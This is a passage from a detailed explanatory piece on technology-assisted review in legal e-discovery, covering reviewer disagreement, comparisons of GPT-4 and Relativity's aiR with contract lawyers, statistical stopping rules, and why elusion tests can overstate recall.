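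Waterloo's method adapted a spam filter and had people read the highest-scored unread documents first, much as in CAL. Cormack and Grossman tested that idea against older protocols in their 2014 paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. They simulated eight reviews, four using TREC 2009 requests and four using real legal matters, with stored coding decisions in place of live reviewers. One protocol trained the software on random documents, another on the documents it was least certain about, and CAL on those it ranked highest. Random training required substantially more reading to reach any given recall. CAL generally did as well as or better than training on uncertain documents, and it did not require the team to decide when to stop training.

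Cormack and Grossman's study did much to move the field from TAR 1.0 to CAL. They were testing their own method, and they measured reading effort, not whether CAL finds more relevant documents than people who read everything.

### How often reviewers disagree

Researchers usually measure agreement between two reviewers by overlap, which is the number of documents both marked relevant divided by the number that at least one marked relevant. If one reviewer marks four documents, the other marks three, and two of those documents were marked by both, the overlap is two out of five, or 40%.

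Two reviewers' relevance judgments often overlap by less than 50%, even when both are experts. Ellen Voorhees of TREC had three professional assessors judge the same documents on 49 topics, and any two overlapped by 42% to 49%. In the Verizon study, overlap was 28% between the two new teams and about 16% between either team and the original production. Barnett and Godjevac (2011), consultants at the records-management company Iron Mountain, compared seven groups of reviewers on one dataset. They also found low agreement and could not call any group's work clearly the best.

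Simple percentage agreement makes reviewers look more consistent than they are on responsive documents. The two Verizon teams gave the same answer on 70% of the 5,000 documents, but about 2,930 of those shared answers were "not responsive". They agreed that only about 580 documents were responsive, and they disagreed on 1,487. A high rate of agreement is generally less informative when responsive documents are rarer.

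There is a long-running dispute about whether reviewers disagree mostly because they make mistakes or because competent lawyers honestly read a request differently. If the disagreements are mostly mistakes, a correct list of responsive documents exists and a careful expert can get close to it. Honest differences in reading would mean that no single list is correct.

Grossman and Cormack think most are slips. They looked at 211 documents from the TREC requests on document destruction and football that the professional reviewers had rejected but that both the competing team and the topic authority considered responsive. They classed 65% as inarguable errors. One was an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m., and another asked a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues. They classed 31% as errors of interpretation, such as rejecting an automatic warning that a mailbox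 was nearly full, which the topic authority had decided to count as being about deleting documents. Only 4% were truly arguable. They made the case at greater length in 2012, in an article with the subtitle *Difference of Opinion or Human Error?*

The 65% figure is convincing up to a point, since no lawyer would defend missing the shredding email. But the authors classified the documents themselves, and the set included only documents on which the topic authority had sided with the machine-assisted team. The 31% could also be counted as differences of opinion, since a lawyer who had never seen the guidelines might reasonably decide that a full mailbox has nothing to do with destroying evidence. That would make 35% of the misses debatable instead of 4%.

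Roitblat's company, OrcaTec (2011), offered another explanation on its blog. It said that reviewers' decisions depend on how well they pick up the evidence in a document, how common responsive documents are, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. Two equally careful reviewers could therefore set different thresholds for calling a document responsive.

The Verizon figures partly support this. The scores above imply that the original reviewers marked about 10% of the sample as responsive, Team A about 24% and Team B about 29%, so the new teams read the request more broadly. But if that were the only difference, Team A would have marked nearly all the documents the original reviewers marked, and it marked only about half of them. Both explanations probably account for some of the disagreement, and no published comparison separates them cleanly.

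### Why measured recall has a ceiling

Whatever the cause, disagreement between reviewers limits the recall that anyone can demonstrate. Suppose a review of 10,000 documents finds exactly the 500 responsive ones. An expert checks everything, recognises 90% of the responsive documents and wrongly marks 1% of the others. The expert's list contains 450 documents that are responsive and 95 that are not. The review found 450 of those 545, so its measured recall is 83%, although it was perfect. If only 100 of the 10,000 were responsive, the same expert would put the perfect review's recall at 48%.

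Recall measures agreement with the expert, so a review that made exactly the same mistakes as the expert would score 100%. No review can be shown to be more accurate than the expert is consistent. Voorhees estimated from her assessors' agreement that 65% recall at 65% precision was about the most any system could practically achieve.

Waterloo and H5 averaged 77% and 85%, well above that level, but this does not refute her. Her assessors worked independently, while the teams could ask the topic authority what counted as relevant and appeal decisions they thought wrong. A lawyer who writes the prompt for a language model and then judges the results has the same advantage, so the score measures how well the model follows that lawyer's reading of the request.

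### Language models against contract lawyers

*Beyond the Bar* (Omrani, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a live US lawsuit. Contract attorneys had already coded about 118,500 documents. The researchers gave GPT-4 the protocol that senior attorneys had originally written for these reviewers, but no coded examples, and had it label a sample. The senior attorneys then coded 547 documents as the reference standard.

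| Reviewer | Estimated recall | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|
| Contract attorneys | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 61% |

GPT-4 achieved its high recall partly by marking most of the collection as responsive. Judging from the sample counts, about 45% of the documents were responsive and GPT-4 marked about 72%. Marking 72% at random would give a recall of about 72%, so GPT-4's 96% is better than chance. But people checking everything it marked would save only about 28% of the reading.

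The contract attorneys' 55% recall also depends heavily on how the senior attorneys coded a few documents. The senior attorneys coded 90 of the documents that the contract attorneys had rejected and GPT-4 had marked responsive, and found 38 responsive. Each of the 90 represents about 610 documents in the collection. If the senior attorneys had coded ten of the 38 as not responsive, the contract attorneys' recall would have been 62%, and GPT-4's precision would have fallen to 53%.

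Those decisions might have been different if the senior attorneys had not been able to see the contract attorneys' codes and GPT-4's output, which included its reasons. *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron, 2026) describes a later study by the law firm Redgrave in which an expert reversed ten of his own decisions after reading an AI tool's reasoning. It is hard to know whether he was correcting errors or had merely been persuaded.

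The contract attorneys had some advantages too. They learned about the case as they worked, while the model had only the first version of the protocol. Omrani and colleagues also note that the attorneys' work later went through quality control, so the 55% does not describe what the requesting party received. Most of the authors worked for Relativity, which was developing a commercial product from the research, and others worked for Redgrave Data.

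Two years later, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) tested Relativity's commercial tool, aiR for Review, on a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. The authors are lawyers at Redgrave, which advises clients on e-discovery and uses such tools itself. They wrote a prompt based on the original review protocol, revised it after trials on batches of 50 documents, and ran it on 1,600 emails and other files.

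Two attorneys who had led the original review then recoded all 1,600 documents, with only one of them reading each document, and found 559 responsive. The tool had marked 554 documents as responsive and was right about 469, for a recall of 84% and a precision of 85%. It had labelled another 368 as borderline. Counting those as responsive would raise recall to 96% and cut precision to 58%.

The article states that the tool identified responsive documents "on par with attorney reviewers" and with fewer false positives, but it gives no recall or precision for the original human reviewers, so readers cannot check the claim against published figures. The two attorneys were instructed not to defer to the tool's labels or the earlier codes, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding them. An excerpt released before publication gave recall as 89%, but the final figure is 84%, as published in the *Journal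 of Technology Law & Policy* issue for the 13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference (2026).

### Applying the results to another case

The precision of 85% would not carry over to most collections. About 35% of the documents in the Keeling sample were responsive, and the tool wrongly marked about 8% of the nonresponsive ones as responsive. With the same error rates and a richness of 5%, precision would be about 35%, because a much larger share of the documents would be nonresponsive.

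Recall varies with the request, although it does not depend on richness in the same arithmetical way. On the same Enron emails, professional reviewers found 79% of the documents about football and 25% of those about financial forecasts. A party could not have predicted from an average of past studies which of these rates it would get.

Recall also depends on the kind of document. Omrani and colleagues left out image files, and Keeling and colleagues excluded about 6% of the documents because they had no text, too little or too much. One issue in the subpoena covered only 2023, and the tool could not use the documents' dates. It found every document on that issue, but four out of five that it marked were wrong. The tool also struggled with the company's workpapers, many of which were templates, checklists that lost their ticked boxes when converted to text, or files that made sense only with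 a separate cover page. After testing the tool on 50 workpapers, the team decided not to use it to sort them by issue.

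## Simulated reviews: when to stop, and what kind of document is missed

Comparisons with live reviewers are expensive, so researchers studying when to stop a review mostly simulate one. They take a collection already labelled for relevance, let CAL software rank it, and look up the stored label whenever a reviewer would have coded a document. Since they know every label, they can calculate true recall after each batch, which no party to a lawsuit can do.

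Researchers who run a simulation to the last document get a complete reading order. They can then apply many stopping rules to that order and see where each would have ended the review and how much people would have read by then. Many simulations take the order from AutoTAR, a version of CAL. Cormack and Grossman designed it to start from a single relevant document and run without special tuning, as they describe in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015). The collections used in simulations include Reuters news stories, medical research papers, Enron emails and the emails of Jeb Bush as governor of Florida.

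*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) sorts stopping rules into three families. Sample-based rules use a random sample that reviewers read only to decide when to stop. Interventional rules change which documents reviewers read. Heuristic rules use only the codes the review produces anyway.

### Sample-based rules

The target method is the ten-document version of the 14-document rule. The review continues until it has found each of ten randomly chosen relevant documents, which gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 70%.

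Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, tested it on 555 search tasks from eight collections, and it reached 70% recall on about 94% of them. They describe the overall rate as well above 95%, which is true if each collection is weighted equally but not if each task is. For the largest group, 249 tasks from a 2004 TREC exercise, the rate was only 89%.

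In those 249 tasks, where relevant documents were rare, reviewers would have read an average of about 170,000 of the 528,000 documents. If only 50 documents in that collection are relevant, reviewers would have to read about 106,000 randomly chosen documents to find ten of them.

Larger samples of test documents often save money, as they let the review stop before the last test document appears. Lewis and colleagues repeated their simulations 100 times for each sample size. For one category of news story, the most expensive run with 14 test documents cost 14 times as much as the most expensive run with 30.

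### Interventional rules

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) gives a stopping rule for researchers who need to find all the studies on a question. The researchers first read documents in the order the software ranks them, then switch to reading the rest in random order.

Suppose ranked reading has found 190 relevant documents and left 10,000 unread, and the team wants 80% recall. If recall were below 80%, at least 48 relevant documents would still be unread, and a random sample of 600 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A team that reads about 600 at random and finds none relevant can therefore stop. For a target of 95% recall, it would have to read about 2,400. If it finds relevant documents in the sample, it has to read further.

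AutoStop, by Li and Kanoulas (2020), samples documents at random throughout the review, favouring those near the top of the ranking, and records each document's chance of selection. A relevant document that had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten, and the sum of these weights estimates the total number of relevant documents. The team stops when the number found is a large enough share of that estimate or, more cautiously, of the upper end of its confidence interval. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, note that the estimate takes about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents and that memory use grows with the square of the collection's size.

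Interventional rules also need software that lets the team change how it selects documents, and most commercial products don't. In the simulations in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025), some other rule almost always found at least as many relevant documents as AutoStop, or a similar rule called S-CAL, without requiring more reading.

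S-CAL looked better in a test by its inventors, Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. They used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, all of which contract lawyers had coded for a study by Redgrave. S-CAL needed the lawyers' codes for only 2,000 of them, then labelled the rest and estimated its own recall at each possible cutoff. Measured against a random sample of 1,000 documents that an expert had coded separately, S-CAL roughly matched Relativity's aiR, which had found 88% of the responsive documents at 29% precision. The sample held only 73 responsive documents, so the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the two.

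### Heuristic rules

The simplest heuristic is to stop after a long run of irrelevant documents, such as 50 or 200. Bron and colleagues report that this often leads to low recall or saves little work.

Cormack and Grossman's knee method uses the same signal more carefully. On a graph of relevant documents found against documents read, the line climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The bend is the knee. The software compares the average yield before the knee with the yield after it, and the team stops when the first is at least six times the second. (The required ratio is higher if the review has found fewer than 150 relevant documents, and no review stops before 1,000 documents.)

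Suppose a team finds 800 relevant documents in the first 2,000 it reviews and 100 more in the next 3,000. The yield has fallen from 40% to a little over 3%, a ratio of about 12, so the team stops.

The table compares the knee and target methods on four of the eight collections in Cormack and Grossman's 2016 simulations. "Success" is the share of tasks on which the method reached 70% recall.

| Collection | Tasks | Target: success | Target: documents read | Knee: success | Knee: documents read |
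|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeb Bush emails, hacker forums, local news | 30 | 100% | 44,079 | 93% | 5,244 |
| Emails of Virginia governor Tim Kaine | 4 | 100% | 119,644 | 100% | 172,774 |
| Reuters news categories | 103 | 96% | 83,412 | 99% | 60,645 |
| TREC 2004 | 249 | 89% | 169,907 | 100% | 7,575 |

The knee method succeeded in about 99% of the 555 tasks. It has no guarantee, but it did better than the method that does. It usually far exceeded its target, with average recall of at least 93% in every collection.

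A party may not want to pay for review beyond its recall target. Yang and colleagues counted overshooting the target as an error and proposed a stopping rule, Quant, that works for any target. The software already gives each document a probability of being relevant. If the probabilities of the unread documents add up to 100, Quant estimates that the review has missed 100 relevant documents. If the probabilities of the documents already read add up to 400, estimated recall is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 80%. A stricter version, QuantCI, puts a confidence interval around the recall estimate, and the team stops only when the lower end reaches the target.

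They tested the rules on 450 simulated reviews of news stories. With a recall target of 70%, QuantCI and the knee method each cost on average 2.4 times as much as a review that stopped at the ideal point. QuantCI typically ended about 21 points of recall from the target, and the knee method about 18. QuantCI was cheaper for targets of 50% and below, and the knee method was cheaper at 90%.

A basic weakness of Quant is that it uses the same model that missed documents to estimate how many were missed. The model would give the engineer's email about squealing a probability near zero, so the email would add almost nothing to the estimate. In the simulations, Quant tended to stop too early on the categories that were hardest for the model to recognise.

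### The newest rules

Bin-Hezam and Stevenson's rule, GRLStop, is probably the strongest recent heuristic. They divided each ranking into 100 batches and trained a small neural network to decide after each batch whether to stop. The network receives the share of relevant documents in each batch read so far and a classifier's estimates for the unread batches. During training, its score rose until the review reached its target and fell with every batch after that.

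In almost every comparison, no other rule achieved both higher recall and less reading than GRLStop. But it often missed its target. The last two columns show a version without the classifier, trained to put high recall ahead of less reading.

| Collection | Tasks | Reached 80% recall | Share of collection read | Recall-first version: reached 80% | Share read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, 2017 | 30 | 70% | 4.5% | 90% | 12.4% |
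| Medical reviews, 2018 | 30 | 63% | 4.7% | 90% | 14.0% |
| Medical reviews, 2019 | 31 | 67% | 4.5% | 93% | 13.9% |
| Enron emails | 2 | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Jeb Bush emails | 34 | 94% | 1.0% | 97% | 1.1% |
| Reuters news | 45 | 78% | 1.5% | 84% | 2.3% |

Only the two Enron tasks come from a TREC Legal Track collection, and they are too few to show much. GRLStop also needs training on finished tasks of a similar kind, which a company facing its first lawsuit over brakes will not have.

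Some researchers no longer aim for recall. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises existing rules for counting relevant documents without considering what information they contain. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping once there is enough evidence for the decision that depends on it. This makes sense for doctors deciding whether a treatment works, since a tenth study that agrees with the first nine may not change their decision. It fits discovery less well, because the searching party is not the one that needs the information, and it must also give the other side responsive documents that are unimportant.

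### Checking a sample until it passes

Review teams commonly draw a random sample before the review, estimate recall from it after every batch, and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that this practice overestimates recall.

Suppose a random sample contains ten relevant documents and the target is 80%, so the team stops when the review finds the eighth. If all the relevant documents are listed in the order the review finds them, the ten sampled ones divide the list into eleven stretches of equal average length. On average, then, the review has found 8/11 of the relevant documents, or 73%, when it reaches the eighth. About two thirds of such reviews stop before they reach 80%, although the team reports 80% every time.

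With 100 relevant documents in the sample, average recall is 79%, so the bias nearly disappears. But 56% of reviews still stop short of the target, because stopping when the estimate equals the target leaves no margin for sampling error.

Repeating an elusion test has a similar effect. Some teams sample the unread documents, stop if the sample contains nothing relevant, and otherwise continue the review and test a new sample. If elusion is 1%, a sample of 300 will contain nothing relevant about 5% of the time. If the team tests five samples and the reading in between barely lowers elusion, the chance that at least one contains nothing relevant is 22%. With ten samples it is 40%. A party that reports only the last sample would appear to have passed a strict test.

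Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also repeat their test as the reading goes on. Lewis and colleagues concluded that, of the earlier rules claiming a statistical guarantee for this kind of review, only the target method provided one.

The remedy is to fix the rule before anyone sees the labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a team can test several cutoffs with one sample, without making the test stricter, if it sets their order beforehand. It could start with the cutoff that requires the most reading and continue down the list until one fails. The team would approve a bad cutoff only if the first bad one on the list passed by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

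### Whether the missed documents cover new topics

A review with 80% recall may still have found everything worth knowing if the missing 20% of relevant documents repeats what is in the other 80%. Roitblat (2020) tested this idea in *Is there something I'm missing?* on 1,676 social media posts that other researchers had labelled as microaggressions (remarks that express prejudice against a minority), mixed with 2,000 other posts.

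He first ran a topic model on the 1,676 relevant posts. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "judge" and "court" or "tennis" and "court", and treats each group as a topic. He set the number of topics at 100 and assigned each post to its strongest topic. Then he trained two classifiers and checked whether any topic appeared only among the posts they missed.

The first classifier was a simple word-frequency model trained on a random selection. It had a recall of 81%, and the posts it found covered all 100 topics. The 318 posts it missed covered 93 of those topics. The second classifier used a simulated CAL review, also stopped at 81% recall. The posts it found again covered all 100 topics, and those it missed covered 92.

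The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Roitblat counted the posts used for training as found, and these were a random three quarters of all the relevant posts. If a topic had five posts, the chance that none of them were in the training set was less than one in a thousand. The CAL result is better evidence because the software chose which posts to read.

The more serious objection is that a topic model may not set a rare but decisive document apart. It has to assign every document, however unusual, to one of its topics. It would probably group the engineer's email ("Front ones squealing again, say nothing to Dave yet") with other messages about noisy brakes. If the review had found one of those, Roitblat's test would count the topic as covered, even if the missed email was the only evidence that anyone had hidden the problem.

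Roitblat acknowledges that his study cannot rule out such "unicorns" but considers them unlikely. He points out that perhaps a dozen of the thousands of documents produced in a typical case reach the courtroom. That could equally be a reason to worry, because if twelve documents decide a case and are no easier to find than the others, a review with 81% recall will find all twelve only about 8% of the time.

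Important documents may be easier to find. Cormack and Grossman looked at 84 tasks from the 2004 TREC collection for which people had marked some documents as highly relevant. The target method typically fell about 8 points short of full recall on all relevant documents and 5 points short on the highly relevant ones. The knee method also did better on the highly relevant documents, while a third method did slightly worse. They draw no firm conclusion from such a small experiment. These were also general search tasks, in which nobody had tried to disguise a document's importance.

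### What simulations leave out

Simulations treat the stored labels as correct and complete, but in several of the collections that Cormack and Grossman used in 2016, nobody had read every document. For the TREC collections of this kind, assessors usually judged only the documents that search systems had ranked highly, and everything else counted as not relevant. If every system missed a document like the engineer's email, the simulation counts it as not relevant, and a stopping rule isn't penalized for missing it too.

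Like the 14-document rule, most simulations count a relevant document as found once it reaches a reviewer. This matters because reviewers disagree. In the opioid documents, the contract lawyers had rejected 34% of those the expert considered responsive. Relativity's older machine-learning tool had brought 97% of the expert's responsive documents to a reviewer, but only 64% remained after the lawyers' decisions. No stopping rule could have prevented that loss, since a rule only determines how much people read.

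Simulations also leave out the parties' incentives, and a producing party may be glad to stop early. The target method's guarantee holds only if nobody who influences the search knows which ten documents are in the target set. A simulation program withholds them from the search, but in a lawsuit the same party draws the set and runs the search. Cormack and Grossman therefore recommend an information barrier between the people who do each job.

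## Reviews that passed the elusion test and had still missed documents

The Redgrave study, whose opioid documents Cormack and Grossman used to test S-CAL, is the clearest published case of a review that passed its elusion test despite missing about a third of the responsive documents. Robert Keeling, Ray Mangum, Eli Nelson and Kevin Reiss released it in June 2026 as a working paper, *Generative AI for Complex Document Review*. They reviewed the same documents once with generative AI and once with CAL, and had an expert check both results.

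### The Redgrave study

The 45,004 documents came from the files of the drug maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it bore on whether someone had followed, broken or recklessly ignored US rules on marketing drugs and handling controlled substances. A document could therefore discuss opioid sales at length and still not be responsive, as Keeling explains in *Results Are In*, a post on the software company Relativity's website.

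For the CAL review, 24 contract lawyers spent 1,123 hours over seven business days coding 34,409 documents in the order Relativity Active Learning served them. They later coded the other 10,595, which the software had not served. The review company that supplied the lawyers writes in Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that the lawyers did not know they were taking part in a study.

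The generative AI review used Relativity's aiR for Review and took about 18 hours of attorney time. Nobody checked the tool's labels before the authors scored them.

The expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing any earlier codes or labels, and found 73 responsive. The table's 95% intervals come from Cormack and Grossman, and the counts in its first two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

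| | Generative AI review | CAL review |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled documents marked responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Of those, responsive according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 88% (78–94%) | 64% (52–75%) |
| Precision | 29% (23–35%) | 39% (30–48%) |

The recall intervals do not overlap, so even 73 responsive documents were enough to show that the generative AI review found more of the documents this expert considered responsive.

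The CAL team had also run the usual check, an elusion sample of the documents the software had not served. The team found nothing responsive in the sample and so estimated recall at 100%.

### Where the missing documents went

The size of that sample makes little difference. If the team had sampled only 300 documents and found none responsive, the upper estimate for responsive documents among the 10,595 would have been about 106. The lawyers had coded roughly 5,400 documents responsive, so even a cautious estimate of recall would have been 98%.

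The estimate was also nearly right about the documents it covered. Of the 73 documents that the expert considered responsive, the software had shown the lawyers about 71. The lawyers coded 47 of those as responsive and rejected the other 24. Scaled to the whole collection, that is about 1,080 responsive documents that someone read and rejected, and about 90 that nobody read during the review.

When a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, such as the engineer's email about squealing, it is left out of the production. The software treats the reviewer's code as correct and lowers the scores of similar documents, such as the colleague's reply. If the reply's score falls far enough, nobody reads it before the review stops. The team then draws its elusion sample from the uncoded documents, so the sample might include the reply but cannot include the email, which already has a code. Elusion in Relativity's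 *Review validation statistics* also covers only uncoded documents.

Training on wrong codes seems to have done little harm in the Redgrave review, since the software still showed the lawyers nearly all of the documents the expert coded as responsive. But the lawyers read 76% of the collection, so the software had a lot of room for error. In a review that stopped after 5%, a few wrong codes early on could do much more harm.

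According to Relativity's *aiR for Review*, a wrong label does not spread this way in generative AI review because the model classifies each document separately and does not learn from earlier ones. But a badly worded prompt would affect every document.

Keeling reports an elusion rate of 3% for the CAL review and 1% for the generative AI review. His CAL rate is higher than the clean sample's because it covers everything the review treated as not responsive, including the documents that lawyers had read and rejected. The CAL review's elusion is therefore 0% or 3%, depending on which documents count as the discard pile.

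The working paper, which Douglas Forrest quotes in his article for ACEDS, attributes the 64% to a combination of the contract lawyers, the vendor's quality control and the team's calibration. Cameron, an analyst at the trade publication Legal IT Insider, thinks this makes the finding more important, because lawyers certify the result of the whole process and have been relying on a check that covers only the software.

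### Whether the two reviews were comparable

Cormack and Grossman object that the study compared two different tasks. In the CAL review, a document counted as found only if a contract lawyer agreed that it was responsive, while the AI's labels counted without that check. Requiring the lawyers' agreement in both reviews lowers the AI's recall to about 60%, against 64% for CAL. Counting everything each tool selected gives a recall of 88% for the AI and 97% for CAL. They conclude that the AI was comparable to the older tool but not better.

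The first comparison is fair. The second makes CAL look better than it should, because to reach 97% recall a party would have to produce all 34,409 documents that the software served, and only about 9% of them were responsive. Cormack and Grossman concede that this would most likely be disproportionate. The study still shows that the AI found more than the kind of CAL review parties commonly run, with far less human work, and that the older tool's recall was low because of the lawyers' decisions.

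Cormack and Grossman developed CAL and S-CAL, and Grossman runs a law and consulting firm that specialises in e-discovery. They could check the study only because Redgrave gave them the data, but Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential, so nobody else can repeat the AI review. Relativity declined to tell them what it charges for heavy use of aiR, so they could not compare costs.

The study also has commercial interests behind it beyond Redgrave's own e-discovery practice. Cimplifi, which describes its role as neutral, sells review services. Relativity makes both tools that Redgrave tested and offers the study for download as *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, which calls the work independent and advertises a 98% reduction in review hours.

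### An Irish lawsuit

The Redgrave study covers one collection and one team of reviewers. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, found similar gaps in a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company, whose administrators were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion. The files contained more than 300 million documents.

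The researchers used 169,000 of these documents and grouped the auditors' requests into ten topics. Ten barristers, working in pairs, were to review each topic twice, once with Grossman and Cormack's CAL tool and once with a leading commercial one, which Forrest identifies as Relativity's. They were to stop when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. The parties settled before the work was finished, so only six topics have a full set of recall estimates for the commercial tool.

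The original reviewers coded an elusion sample for each topic, and a second pair then recoded it. An independent reviewer coded a stratified sample without seeing any earlier codes. That sample included documents that both tools had found, documents that only one had found, and 1,600 that neither had found.

| Topic | Elusion sample, original reviewers | Elusion sample, second pair | Layered sample, blind |
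|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion sample gave a recall estimate 16 to 36 points higher than the layered sample did on five of the six topics, and 14 points lower on topic 4.

These gaps are not quite settled, because *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same project but gives somewhat different figures for the layered samples. Topic 3 is 88% instead of 69%, which nearly removes the gap there. The gaps on topics 1, 5, 7 and 9 remain, at 15 to 32 points.

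The number of documents the barristers found with each tool gives a cruder check that does not depend on the layered samples. On topic 10, they marked roughly 23,500 documents relevant with the CAL tool, although they never finished that review, and about 8,100 with the commercial tool. If their first judgments of relevance were correct, the review with the commercial tool had found at most about a third of the relevant documents. The original reviewers had estimated its recall at 89% from their elusion sample.

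O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using elusion tests. Their tool did better than the commercial one on all six topics, and they did the project partly to persuade an Irish court that the tool was good enough to use. Three of the five authors worked at Grant Thornton Ireland, which was helping the administrators with the discovery. The other two were Grossman and Cormack.

Harbison and colleagues also describe barristers who had the same briefing but came to judge relevance differently. In one review, four barristers worked in parallel, and by their 42nd batch three of them had each reached a batch with only 3% of documents marked relevant. The fourth, who had developed a broader idea of the topic, was still marking 86% relevant in his 47th. The software was learning from all four. When both members of a pair coded the same documents, they agreed on between 56% and 97% of them.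 One topic had two pairs, which agreed on 89% and 56% of documents.

### What reviewers find in a rejected pile

Reviewers also tend to find too few of the responsive documents in an elusion sample because they usually know where the sample came from. They know that the software rejected these documents, that the review is nearly over, and that every responsive document they find lowers the recall estimate and may mean more work. Harbison and colleagues believe that this leads reviewers, consciously or unconsciously, to apply a stricter standard for responsiveness.

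Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that when reviewers know or can guess how a document was coded before, nobody can put a limit on the error in the estimate of what the review missed. They compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. Investigators found that Hans gave the right answer only when the questioner knew it, because he was picking up unintended cues.

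The Irish samples that two pairs coded are some evidence on this, though they don't isolate the effect. Using new reviewers did not consistently lower the recall estimates. The second pair's codes gave a higher recall than the original reviewers' codes on six of the ten topics, a lower one on three, and the same on one. But the second pair probably also knew that it was coding an elusion sample. If so, the comparison tests only whether reviewers protect their own earlier work.

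The two pairs of reviewers sometimes disagreed widely. On topic 10, the original reviewers' codes gave a recall of 89% and the second pair's gave 15%. The review had found about 8,100 documents and left 145,000 unread, so the original reviewers must have marked less than 1% of the sample relevant, and the second pair about 31% of the same documents. Topic 6 was so ambiguous that reviewers could justify rejecting almost anything, and the two pairs' samples gave recalls of 98% and 100%.

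Laboratory experiments complicate the idea that reviewers are less likely to recognize relevant documents when few of the documents they read are relevant. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack (2016) had people judge the same test documents mixed with different sets of other documents. People judged 54% of the test documents relevant when the other documents were chosen at random or because the software was unsure about them, but 42% when the others were the ones the software ranked highest. In an earlier experiment, Smucker and Jethani (2010) also found that people were more likely to judge a document relevant in a list with few relevant documents than in a list with many.

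One explanation is that a borderline document seems more relevant next to obviously irrelevant ones. If this were the only influence, reviewers would mark too many documents relevant in an elusion sample. But a review team has a reason to want a low count, which people in a laboratory mostly lack. The two influences probably work in opposite directions, and neither experiment shows which is stronger in a lawsuit.

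Contrast could also affect the main review. CAL gives reviewers the most promising documents first, so they might reject borderline documents that they would have accepted in a random batch. Harbison and colleagues had the opposite impression in Ireland, where batches with the most relevant documents seemed to make barristers more willing to accept doubtful ones, but they did not test this separately.

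### Putting the test inside the review

A team can keep reviewers from treating test documents differently by not telling them which documents are part of the test. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two designs that do this by mixing blind assessments into the review, and illustrates them with the Irish lawsuit.

The designs are meant to remove a circularity. In most lawsuits, the same reviewers code the documents used to train the software, decide when to stop, and validate the result. If those reviewers misread the request, the software learns their misreading and the validation repeats it.

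Both designs compare TAR with what the reviewers would have found by reading everything. In a simplified, invented example, a team slips 1,000 randomly chosen documents into the reviewers' ordinary queue, and two reviewers code each one independently. The first reviewer's codes are the standard, and the second reviewer's represent a full manual review. If the first reviewer marks 100 documents responsive and the second marks 65 of the same ones, a full manual review has a recall of 65%. If the TAR production contains 62 of the 100, its recall is 62%, which is almost as good as reading everything, even though it looks poor on its own.

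The random documents have to include some that the software would never have selected for review, or the comparison would leave out the documents it missed. The standard used for the comparison can be imperfect, because its mistakes count against both methods.

The Redgrave data let us compare CAL with reading everything, because the contract lawyers eventually coded all 45,004 documents. They accepted about 66% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. The CAL review, which stopped with 10,595 documents unread, found 64%, so by this measure it lost only about two percentage points of recall.

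That is a fair way to judge the software, but it does not help the requesting party, which is still missing about a third of what the expert would have produced. It is also an easy standard to meet if the reviewers are bad. Cormack and Grossman point out that lawyers widely accept a review by contract lawyers as a reasonable basis for production, so a producing party could argue that matching such a review is enough. A requesting party could reply that the expert's sample showed how much the contract lawyers were missing, and that the producing party should have corrected the problem.

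### The expert who changed his mind

The 64% figure depends on one expert's judgment, and the Redgrave authors also tested how firm that judgment was. After finishing the blind sample, he looked again at 151 documents that he had coded not responsive and the AI had marked responsive, this time with access to the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed ten to responsive and moved another six to borderline.

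Keeling presents this as the AI helping an expert find documents he had missed. He stresses that the expert stood by most of his decisions and so was not simply deferring to the software.

Cameron sees a problem whether or not the changes were right. If they were right, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%, which makes him about as fallible as the AI he was grading. If they were wrong, the AI had led the expert to reverse correct decisions. Redgrave had no second expert to determine whether the changes were right. Also, nobody showed the expert an argument for rejecting a document he had accepted.

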